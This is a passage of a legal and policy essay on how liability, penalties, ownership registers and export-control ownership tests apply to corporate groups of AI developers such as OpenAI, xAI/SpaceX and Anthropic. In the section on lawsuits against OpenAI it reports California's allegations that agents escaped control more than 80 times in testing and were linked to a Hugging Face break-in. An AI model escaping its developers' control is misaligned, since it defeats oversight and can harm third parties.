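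The law of the place where Europe Ltd was formed matters too, because courts usually apply that law when deciding whether to pierce a company's veil. If Europe Ltd is English, *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) confines piercing to cases where someone uses a company to escape a duty they already have. Parent set up Europe Ltd to sell the model before anyone was hurt, so an attempt to pierce the veil would fail. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019) that a parent can owe a duty of care directly to people its subsidiary harms, if the parent was sufficiently involved in running the activity that harmed them.

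### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes will take too little care. It treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to them. If Europe Ltd has $50 million in assets and causes $1 billion of harm, it bears at most 5% of the damage. It may bear less, because lenders with a claim on specific assets get paid from those assets first.

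Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of the $1 billion accident, and a monitoring system costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The system would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year (0.5% of $1 billion), so it is worth buying. But it would save Europe Ltd only $250,000 a year (0.5% of $50 million), so Europe Ltd would lose money by buying it.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If the monitoring system counts as reasonable care, buying it removes Europe Ltd's liability, which is worth $500,000 a year (1% of $50 million) but still less than the system costs. A company would need $400 million of assets before the system paid for itself under strict liability, and $200 million under negligence. Shavell's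 analysis therefore gives some reason to prefer negligence when companies are thinly funded, although a court must then decide what counts as reasonable care for an AI model.

These figures include only court-ordered damages, but Parent also wants to protect its sales. If the accident would cost the group 5% of a year's revenue, or $500 million, the system would save another $2.5 million a year on average, and Parent would want Europe Ltd to buy it. This incentive is weakest when customers would not connect the accident with the rest of the group, for example because the subsidiary uses a different name.

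There is evidence of this effect in other industries. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the *Bestfoods* decision with subsidiaries whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% in the first group, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution control. This shows that a change in a parent's legal exposure can alter how a subsidiary behaves, although the size of the effect may not carry over to AI developers, which depend on a few well-known products and employ many people who care about safety.

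### The case for limited liability

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), defend the separation of companies because it divides assets into pools that different creditors can rely on. Investors in Chips LLC need to know what its processors are worth and whether Research LLC will pay its rent. If every company in the group were liable for the others' debts, these investors would also have to judge whether the model might disable a hospital. They would demand a higher return or refuse to invest.

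Limited liability protects owners from a company's creditors, while what Hansmann and Kraakman call "affirmative asset partitioning" protects the company's assets from its owners' creditors. If Parent went bankrupt, its creditors could take its shares in Services Inc., but they could not seize the subsidiary's computers ahead of the subsidiary's own creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this second protection the more important contribution of company law, because businesses could not easily create it by contract.

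This argument is strong when the creditors are lenders and suppliers, who can charge for the risk or ask for a guarantee. It is much weaker for accident victims, who never agreed to deal with a company that had only $50 million. Hansmann and Kraakman made this point in an earlier article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), which proposed making shareholders pay for accidents in proportion to their holdings. Their defence of separate companies is therefore compatible with making Parent pay the hospital's patients.

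Compulsory insurance could reduce the problem without changing which company is liable. An insurer would have to pay damages that exceed Europe Ltd's assets, and it could demand the monitoring system before selling a policy. But an insurer that saw only Europe Ltd's records would have trouble pricing a risk that depends on how Research LLC trained the model.

Insurers may also be unable to cover the losses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Insurance did not fully pay even for a more ordinary claim, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In the IPO filing, Anthropic also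 disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without limit.

A minimum capital rule would require the company to hold more money. In the example, Europe Ltd would buy the monitoring system under the negligence rule if it held $200 million. But to bear the whole $1 billion loss, it would need $1 billion in reserve, which is five times its annual revenue, and a small independent reseller could never raise that much. Regulators would also have to check that the money stayed in the company. Banks accept this kind of supervision, and their parent companies have a duty to support them.

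Making the whole group liable avoids having to set money aside in each subsidiary. A group with $10 billion of revenue can probably pay for a $1 billion accident. Liability would also give Parent a reason to find out what Europe Ltd is doing. The main risk is that Parent would hand risky work to an independent company with few assets, so the rule would need to cover some firms that Parent controls by contract. If the harm exceeds what the entire group owns, no rule about groups can make up the difference.

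Group-wide liability seems the best starting point for AI accidents, with insurance to cover part of what the group can't pay. If only accident victims could claim against the whole group, lenders could still deal with one company at a time, which would preserve most of what Hansmann and Kraakman value. Lenders would still have to allow for the chance that victims of accidents elsewhere in the group would have claims competing with their own.

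### What SpaceX took on when it bought xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI kept the two companies' liabilities legally separate, but SpaceX soon paid many of xAI's debts. After the two-step merger, the old xAI corporation's debts and legal claims passed to its successor, X.AI Holdings LLC, as merger law ordinarily requires. If xAI had merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would have been liable for them.

Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* reported in February 2026 that the structure helped insulate SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits involving X, the social network that xAI owned. At the time, X was under investigation in Europe over accusations that Grok had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children.

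Reuters also wrote that the deal protected SpaceX from "any legal liability" arising from xAI, which overstates the protection. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer it interviewed, said only that an acquired company's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. SpaceX could still be liable for its own conduct, especially now that one of its senior vice presidents runs xAI. If he has no formal post at xAI, it would be easier to argue that his decisions were SpaceX's.

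The merger was also structured to keep xAI's lenders from demanding immediate repayment, which lenders can often do when a borrower changes owners. According to Reuters, xAI had taken on $12 billion of debt when it bought X and had borrowed at least $5 billion more. An analyst at the research firm CreditSights thought the lenders probably could not have demanded repayment anyway, because Musk controlled both companies.

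Bond traders seem to have expected SpaceX to support xAI's debt regardless. xAI's $3 billion of 12.5% bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before the merger to 113.5 shortly after it. In March, SpaceX borrowed $20 billion and used it to repay those bonds and loans owed by X and xAI, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX had a commercial reason to refinance, since the new loan's interest rate was at most 1.75 percentage points above a market benchmark.

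Three subsidiaries guaranteed SpaceX's new loan: X Corp., X.AI LLC and CTC Property LLC, the company named on the air permit for xAI's turbines in Memphis. Because the guarantee is "joint and several", the lenders could demand the full debt from any of them if SpaceX defaulted. Someone who won a lawsuit against X.AI LLC might have to compete for its assets with lenders owed up to $20 billion.

The refinancing did not necessarily leave claimants worse off. The old notes were secured, so their holders had the right to be paid first from the pledged assets, while the new loan is unsecured. SpaceX also had to repay the loan from the proceeds of its stock-market listing within six months of receiving them, so the guarantee may be short-lived.

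A company can also guarantee the obligations of another company in its group, as SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries did for xAI's chip leases with Valor. A woman whose face appears in a fake Grok image could not bargain for a guarantee as Valor could, so she would have to use one of the other routes to collect from SpaceX.

Whether she needs to depends on how much money xAI's companies have. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. The group had $15.9 billion in cash at the end of March 2026, but that consolidated figure is not broken down by company.

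SpaceX's shareholders still have reason to care about xAI's safety record. The prospectus warned them about xAI's exposure to California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). A fine on xAI lowers the value of the group even if SpaceX does not have to pay it. The D&O Diary (2026), a publication on directors' liability, argued that the merger also brought xAI's legal risks within the SpaceX board's duty of oversight. That gives directors a reason to ask what happens inside xAI. But if they breached that duty, the damages would normally go to SpaceX or its shareholders, not to people harmed by Grok.

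### Which OpenAI companies to sue

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have named different companies in its long corporate chain. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) named five companies and chief executive Sam Altman. On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit brought with Public Citizen and two other organisations, named only two companies. Four days later, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named the same two.

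| Suit | OpenAI defendants | What they are said to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Attorney General | OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI Group PBC; OpenAI Holdings, LLC; OpenAI Global, LLC; OpenAI OpCo, LLC; Altman | Built a product OpenAI knew was unsafe and marketed it as reliable and child-friendly |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund | OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI Group PBC | Developed AI systems that they knew they could not reliably control |
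| California Attorney General | OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI Group PBC; "Does 1–100" | Tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about safety |

The two November complaints define the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI", and their opening allegations do not separate what each did. Florida's complaint distinguishes at least the Foundation, which it describes as the nonprofit that governs the organisation and publishes the "Model Specifications" for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a specification caused harm, the Foundation's role in publishing it would support a claim based on the Foundation's own conduct, which is stronger than one based on its 26% stake in the PBC.

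California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

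Neither November suit names OpenAI OpCo, the company that the Alabama Attorney General subpoenaed in August. California's suit includes "Does", which are placeholders for defendants whose identity or role the state does not yet know. California procedure allows the state to substitute real names later. If the evidence shows that OpenAI OpCo ran the July tests, the state can try to add it as a defendant.

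Naming several companies protects a plaintiff from suing only the wrong one, and lets it demand documents from each of them as a party. It may also increase the penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Adding a second defendant could double the total, but the way a court counts violations could change it far more. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of a million misled users, they would owe up to $5 billion.

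The state must still prove what each defendant did. Both November suits use the Unfair Competition Law, and in *Emery v. Visa* (2002) a California appeals court held that a defendant is liable under that law only if it personally participated in the unlawful practice and had control over it. The Foundation could argue that it only appointed directors and approved major decisions, and the PBC could argue that a subsidiary employed the engineers and ran the tests. Both arguments would be weaker if internal records showed that the same small group of executives made the decisions for every company.

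A judgment against OpenAI Group PBC could also be hard to collect. It would reach the company's ownership stake in the companies below it, but those companies' own creditors would have first claim on their assets. This would matter mainly if the whole group became insolvent.

Which company has the money matters less for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, because the order must bind a company that can stop the tests. A parent can usually instruct the subsidiaries it controls. The private suit asks only for such orders. It also names two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, an LLC and a corporation, but not the listed SpaceX parent. If those two companies don't control the training, the plaintiffs may have to add one that does.

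### Who pays penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 imposes civil penalties only on a "large frontier developer". The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the developer's own safety framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act also penalises large frontier developers, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither act gives accident victims a share of these penalties, so victims would have to bring ordinary lawsuits.

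Suppose again that Research LLC alone trained the example group's model, and that it fails to report an incident in California. Research LLC counts as large because its affiliates earn $10 billion. The act makes only Research LLC liable for the penalty, even though Services Inc. earns nearly all the revenue. If Research LLC had no affiliates, it would still have to report incidents, but the penalty provision would not apply because its revenue would be below $500 million.

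If Research LLC and Tuning LLC share the training, no one would owe a penalty under a literal reading of SB 53. In New York, where the two may count as one person, the attorney general would probably sue both. The RAISE Act does not specify whether each would owe the whole penalty or only a share.

Parent would probably pay a $1 million penalty imposed on Research LLC, because the amount is 0.01% of the group's annual revenue and refusing to pay could put the subsidiary's assets at risk, including any model weights it owns. The judgment-proof problem matters much more for a $1 billion accident than for penalties of this size.

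California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to hold affiliates jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages or the enforcement of court orders. A parent company could have defeated such a claim by showing that it created its subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons, even if the victims then went unpaid. Penalties for the most serious violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, those maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million, which would have given a developer a reason to put the work in a company that couldn't pay.

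## Registers of owners and what they leave out

An accident victim who wants to collect from a developer's parent company, or an auditor who wants a sister company's records, first has to find out which companies are in the group. An obvious place to look is a register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, whoever is named on paper. Governments set up these registers mainly to catch criminals who hide money in shell companies, and the registers contain only part of the information an AI auditor needs.

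### Which way a register points

A company files its own entry in the register. The entry names each person who owns more than a set share of the company, often 25%, or controls it in some other way, and includes enough personal detail to distinguish people with the same name.

| Register | Who counts as an owner | Who can look | How officials check entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, as Congress designed it | A person with at least 25% or "substantial control" | Federal security and law enforcement agencies, state police with a court's permission, and banks with the company's consent | No routine check when a company files |
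| United Kingdom | A person with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or significant influence | Anyone, free of charge | Identity checks on individuals, and a power to query or reject filings |
| European Union, from July 2027 | A person with at least 25%, or control by other means | Authorities, banks, and people with a "legitimate interest" | Registrars must verify entries and can inspect a company's premises |

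Police who find dirty money in a company's account want to trace ownership up from the company to a person. An AI auditor who starts at Research LLC also needs to go up to Parent, but then has to go down to everything Parent controls and sideways to Tuning LLC. The parent records in the LEI system also run upwards, from a company to its parents.

An auditor can sometimes use a register to find companies under common control by searching for every entry that names the same owner. The auditor needs permission to search, and the results include only companies that file in that register and in which the owner's stake is above the threshold.

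### The original US law

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. The U.S. Code section *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* covers companies formed by filing a document with a state, and foreign companies registered to do business in one. These companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Under FinCEN's rule, this included senior officers who owned no shares.

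The act exempted 23 types of organisation. According to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), most of them already reported to some other authority, and the rest seemed unlikely to launder money. Four of the exemptions matter for AI developers:

- companies with publicly traded shares;
- tax-exempt nonprofits;
- "large operating companies", which have more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an office there, and more than $5 million in gross receipts on the previous year's tax returns;
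- subsidiaries of any of these.

The law firm Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company could count the receipts of businesses it owned but not the employees of its affiliates. The subsidiary exemption applied only if exempt owners held or controlled 100% of the company, according to FinCEN guidance reprinted in Akin's *New Guidance on the Subsidiary Exemption*.

The table shows how the original law applies to two versions of the example group, assuming that Chips LLC has few employees and that some of its investors are not exempt.

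| Entity | If Parent is listed | If Parent is private and has five employees |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Exempt | Must file |
| Research LLC | Exempt | Probably must file, because it has no income tax return of its own |
| Tuning LLC | Exempt | Probably must file, for the same reason |
| Services Inc. | Exempt | Exempt if it has an American office and more than 20 employees there |
| Europe Ltd | Exempt | Must file only if registered in a US state |
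| Chips LLC | Must file | Must file |

If Parent is listed on a stock exchange, only Chips LLC reports to FinCEN, and its report may not mention Parent. The statute seems to require a company to name any exempt owner, but under FinCEN's guidance it does so only in place of a person who would otherwise count as a beneficial owner through that exempt owner. Nobody can reach the 25% threshold through Parent's 20% stake. The report would identify whoever manages Chips LLC and any investor who owns at least 25% of it, but would not mention Research LLC or the lease.

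SpaceX, Anthropic and Alphabet are all listed, so the original law would now exempt them and every company they wholly own. OpenAI is private, so its exemption would depend on which company employs its staff. If OpenAI Group PBC had more than 20 employees of its own, it would be exempt, and so would the companies it wholly owns. If everyone worked for OpenAI OpCo, several holding companies above it would have to file, because the exemption passes down to subsidiaries but not up to parents. The law would probably also cover outlying entities such as Aestas, which holds employees' equity.

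An AI regulator could not have relied on the reports anyway, because the act made them confidential. A state agency could get them only if a court authorised it to seek them in a law enforcement investigation. A private auditor had no right to them.

### The exemption of American companies

Companies had to start reporting their owners under the US Corporate Transparency Act in January 2024. After a series of court challenges, the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against American companies in March 2025 and issued an interim rule that exempted them all. GAO reports that the rule cut the number of companies that had to file from about 32.6 million to roughly 20,000.

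The exemption became permanent in August 2026. Only foreign companies registered in a US state must still report, and they leave out American owners (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). In the example group, the five American companies now report nothing. Europe Ltd would have to file only if it registered in a US state and had no exemption of its own.

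On 27 October, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). The act lets the Treasury, with the written agreement of the US attorney general and the homeland security secretary, exempt a further "class of entities" if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful in fighting crime. In their complaint, the states argue that "The executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking" (Singh, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, 2026). Exempting more than 99% of the companies that Congress meant to cover does look like a repeal, but the Treasury can answer that the act sets no limit on the size of a class.

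FinCEN also plans to delete what American companies and owners have already reported, and will finish by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The act requires FinCEN to keep each company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist, and the states have asked the court to stop the deletion. Sidley notes that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. The exemption remains in force while the case continues. Even if the states win, the 23 original exemptions will still apply, so the listed AI developers will remain almost entirely absent from the register.

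Other American records supply little of the missing information. According to GAO, most states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors but not its shareholders, and a company applying to the IRS for an employer identification number names one "responsible party". Banks still have to ask many corporate customers who owns them when those customers first open an account. An auditor could ask the group for copies of what each company told its bank, since a company has reason not to mislead its bank.

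### The British register

Since 2016, most British companies have had to report their "people with significant control" to Companies House, which publishes the entries online. The public sees an owner's name, nationality, and month and year of birth, but not a home address. Anyone can download the whole register and search it by owner.

Suppose Europe Ltd is British. If Parent's shares trade on a major American exchange, Europe Ltd's entry names Parent as its owner. But if Parent is an unlisted American company, Europe Ltd must instead look for someone with a majority stake in Parent. If nobody has one, Europe Ltd can lawfully state that nobody qualifies, and the entry omits the company that owns all its shares. An auditor would have to find Parent's name in Europe Ltd's accounts.

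Companies House accepted almost any properly completed form until March 2024, when it gained the power to query and reject filings. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and owners to verify their identity, with existing ones following over the next year. The check confirms that people are who they claim to be, but not that they own the shares. Where the owner is a company, as at Europe Ltd, there may be no individual owner to check.

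A different British rule is more useful to an AI auditor. In its annual accounts, a British parent generally has to list all its subsidiaries, however small, and any other company in which it holds 20% or more. If Parent were British, its accounts would name all five of the other companies, including Chips LLC. The American rule on subsidiary lists would let Parent leave out at least two of them. The British rule does not cover American parents, and most frontier developers are in the United States.

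### European registers after the 2022 ruling

A 2018 EU directive required every member state to open its register of owners to the public. On 22 November 2022, in a Luxembourg case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement. It held that public access to owners' details was a serious interference with privacy, and that the EU had not shown this access was necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost immediately.

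The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive builds on this, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to give such people access. An AI auditor trying to find out which company trained a model would have trouble qualifying, because the interest has to relate to money laundering or terrorist financing.

From 10 July 2027, a new EU regulation will set common rules on what companies report about their owners. A company with other companies between it and its owners will have to describe the chain, giving each company's name, registration number and share. That would show Parent above Europe Ltd, but not Research LLC or Tuning LLC, because they are not in the chain.

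Subsidiaries of a widely held parent often have no qualifying owner. Under the EU rules, such a company reports its own senior managers instead. If Europe Ltd were Irish and nobody held 25% of Parent, a search for the people behind Europe Ltd would return Europe Ltd's own managers.

### How accurate the entries are

Most of the evidence comes from Britain, because its register is open for outsiders to study. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 registered owners listed as under two years old, including one not yet born. More than 335,000 companies stated that they had no qualifying owner. Many of them may have been right, since a company with five equal shareholders has no owner above the 25% threshold.

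Odd birth dates are easy to spot, but they are better evidence of careless filing than of deceit, because a false entry that names a real adult with a valid passport would look normal. Singapore also requires companies to keep records of their controllers, yet there is a dispute over who really owns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

Britain has a separate register of foreign companies that own property. In 2023, researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick found that essential information about the owners was missing or hidden from the public for 71% of properties held through foreign shell companies. Most of this was due to gaps in the rules, such as their treatment of trusts, rather than companies breaking them. Large AI developers similarly have lawyers and little reason to name a false owner, so an auditor is more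 likely to find a correct entry that leaves out the company they need than a false one.

### New York's ownership statements

New York will soon have a register for AI developers alone. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 without a current disclosure statement. It files the statement with the office that administers the RAISE Act. The statement must include:

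- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its owners;
- three contacts for official questions.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the owners are everyone who has held a beneficial interest of 5% or more at any time in the past five years. If either is listed, only those with 50% or more count. OpenAI would therefore have to name at least the Foundation and Microsoft.

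The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the reported information changes materially or the model's ownership changes. This last trigger could be valuable. If Tuning LLC sold the model's weights to Services Inc., the sale would require a new statement even though Parent owns both companies. A licence that gave Services Inc. full use of the model might not require one, because ownership would not change.

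Section 1428 does not require a developer to disclose its affiliates. If Research LLC alone trained the example group's model, its statement would name Parent and give Research LLC's trading names, but it would not have to mention Services Inc., which sells the model, or Chips LLC, which owns the processors. This omission is strange because Research LLC must already know who its affiliates are and add up their revenue to tell whether it has to file. New York's revenue test, like California's, includes affiliates, according to the definitions reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI.

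The office can probably correct this without new legislation, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". That phrase would have little effect if the legislature's list of contents were complete, as a developer might argue it is. The office could ask for a chart of every company that trains, hosts, sells or owns the model, with each company's registration number.

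The penalty for not filing, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The daily penalty would total $365,000 over a full year, about what the example group earns in 20 minutes. That amount is unlikely to deter anyone, but operating without a statement is also unlawful, and the act allows other penalties. The penalty clause covers "any person" that develops, deploys or operates the model without a current statement, so it might apply to Services Inc. if Research LLC had not filed.

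### SpaceX and Anthropic under the New York rule

Section 1428 does not define "interest", which could mean a share of the equity, a share of the votes, or either. At SpaceX and Anthropic, which meaning applies affects who appears in the statement.

| Holder | If the test is 50% of the equity | If the test is 50% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, in its xAI subsidiaries | Named | Named |
| Musk, through SpaceX | Named only if he owns half of SpaceX's equity | Named |
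| Anthropic's Founder LLC | Not named | Named |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not named | Not named |

Musk holds roughly 82.4% of SpaceX's votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. If all of one owner's shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, that owner would need only about 32% of the equity to hold 82.4% of the votes. An equity test could therefore miss someone who can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

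Neither test would include Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in the statement, even though the trust generally elects most of the company's directors. A test like Britain's, which counts the power to appoint most of the board, would include it. American securities law generally treats anyone with the power to vote a share as its beneficial owner. If the office adopted that definition, the statement would list Musk and the Founder LLC, but still might not list the trust.

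The drafting creates another difference between the two groups. The 5% rule applies if the developer "or" its ultimate parent is private. An xAI subsidiary is a private company with a listed parent, so on a literal reading both rules apply and it must also list everyone who indirectly owns 5% of it. If Anthropic, PBC is itself the developer, only the 50% rule applies, because its own shares are listed. The legislature probably didn't intend a developer's duty to depend on whether it sits at the top of its group. The office could remove the difference by applying only the 50% rule to every group with a listed parent. The public would lose little information about shareholders, because federal securities rules already make listed companies disclose holders of more than 5% of their voting shares.

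### Privacy and cost

The privacy objection has some force where a register holds home addresses and passport numbers, as FinCEN's does, because a leak could expose owners to fraud or harassment. Business groups also argued that the Corporate Transparency Act was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected that argument and held that Congress had the power to pass the act (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The Supreme Court has since declined to hear two other challenges (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

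The American and European decisions are fairly easy to reconcile, because the American court upheld a confidential register for officials, while the European court struck down public access. A list of a developer's affiliates raises much less of a privacy problem than either register, since it contains companies and not people's addresses. A developer could fairly object that the list would reveal a planned data centre or acquisition to competitors. The office could address this by keeping recent additions confidential for a time.

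The Treasury's case against the federal register was mainly about cost. Singh reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the final rule as removing a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". Cost is a reasonable concern for a hairdresser with an LLC and no accountant. When FinCEN wrote the original rule in 2022, it estimated that a first report would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for one with a complex structure. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the risks that the exemption created, and the Treasury disagreed.

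Those figures add up to billions of dollars across 32.6 million companies, but there are only a few frontier developers. A group with 100 companies, each paying $2,600, would spend $260,000 on its first set of reports. It could probably spend less, because its tax and legal departments already keep most of the list.

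## Ownership tests in US export controls

Exporters of advanced American chips have to check who owns the buyer, because some companies may not receive the chips without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. A listed company could try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary, so BIS needs a way to decide when an owner's restrictions also apply to a company it owns. It has used tests based on legal separateness, percentage ownership and the location of the group's headquarters.

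### The "legally distinct" standard

For years BIS treated a listed company's subsidiaries, parents and sister companies as legally distinct from it. The listing did not restrict exports to an unlisted subsidiary unless the subsidiary was acting as an agent, front or shell for the listed company.

BIS therefore had to list affiliates by name. In May 2019 it listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates. It added 46 more that August and 38 a year later. It listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not list six of Inspur's subsidiaries until March 2025. For those two years, Inspur's listing did not by itself restrict sales to those subsidiaries.

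This standard is easy to follow, since an exporter can search the list for the buyer's name. But a listed company can form a new subsidiary in days. Proving that the subsidiary is a front takes evidence of who gives it instructions and where the goods end up, and the group holds most of that evidence.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS replaced this standard with the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, a foreign company faces its owners' licence requirements if restricted owners together hold at least 50% of it. If the owners face different requirements, the strictest applies. Restricted owners include everyone on the Entity List, companies on a separate list of military users, and some people under financial sanctions.

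An exporter can apply the rule as follows:

1. Start a list of restricted owners with everyone that the government has named.
2. For each company not on the list, add up the stakes that restricted owners hold in it directly.
3. If the total is 50% or more, add the company to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nobody.

Suppose the government has named A and B. A owns 35% of company C, B owns 15% of C, and C owns 50% of company D. A also owns 49% of company E, which owns all of company F. The last column of the table shows A and B's combined economic share of each company, calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain.

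| Company | Direct stakes of restricted owners | Restricted? | A and B's multiplied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 35% + 15% = 50% | Yes | 50% |
| D | 50%, held by C | Yes | 25% |
| E | 49% | No | 49% |
| F | None, because E is not restricted | No | 49% |

The rule restricts D, in which A and B have an economic share of only 25%, but not F, in which A has 49%. This is because the exporter applies the 50% test separately at each level and, once C is restricted, counts all of C's stake in D. This approach has some logic, because whoever directs C can use all of C's votes in D. If the stake at every level were 50%, the rule would still restrict a company five levels down, where the listed owners' economic share would be about 3%.

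The cut-off is also sharp. If B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, C and D would no longer be restricted, even though A and B's multiplied share of D would fall only from 25% to 24.5%. An exporter is supposed to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and examine the buyer more closely, but the stake does not trigger the licence requirement.

Control without ownership does not count toward the 50% either. If A's 49% of E carried 90% of the votes, E would still be outside the rule. The US Treasury, which has long used a similar 50% test for financial sanctions, dealt with this problem with En+, a Russian energy and metals group. In 2019 it lifted sanctions on En+ after Oleg Deripaska, whom it had sanctioned, cut his stake from about 70% to 44.95%. It also required him to limit his votes to 35% and accept a board with a majority of independent directors. These extra conditions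 mattered because an owner with less than 50% of a company can still control it.

Ownership tests are harder to apply when some owners are unknown. Suppose an exporter knows that a listed owner, A, holds 35% of company H but cannot find out who holds another 20%. Listed owners could then hold anywhere from 35% to 55% of H. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows of a listed owner must establish the percentage or get a licence before shipping. This gives the buyer a reason to reveal its owners, because it could otherwise lose the sale. An exporter that finds no sign of a listed owner may ship, but it can still face a civil penalty if one turns up later. Ownership registers are of limited help because many are closed to the public or leave out owners below 25%.

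The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and the legally distinct standard applied again. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. BIS plans to consider the public comments on the Affiliates Rule in later rulemaking, so the rule may change before exporters have to apply it again.

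### The headquarters test

US controls on advanced chips use a different test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters rather than on a list of names. An exporter needs a licence to supply these chips to a company that has its headquarters in Macau or in a country in "Country Group D:5", or whose ultimate parent does. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the restriction by buying through a new subsidiary in Singapore, however many companies it puts in between.

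The headquarters test can have a clear result even when it is hard to say who controls a company. At Anthropic, either the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the founders' company might count as the controller, but both appear to be American, so an exporter would get the same result whichever it treated as the controller.

The test works less well when ownership is spread out. Suppose 100 Chinese investors each own 0.6% of a company headquartered in Singapore, where all its managers work. Together they hold 60%, but none of them is its parent. In other cases, a single Chinese shareholder may control a company with a stake of less than 50%. Whether that shareholder counts as the ultimate parent depends on how the regulator defines a parent.

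"Headquarters" is also less precisely defined than a shareholding. It might mean where a company was formed, where it has its registered office or where its executives work, and a group can put these in three different countries.

An ownership test can combine the percentage owned with the location of the owners' headquarters. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they were more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported places such as China. The rule covers a joint venture headquartered in Singapore but mostly owned by Chinese companies, even if none of them is its parent.

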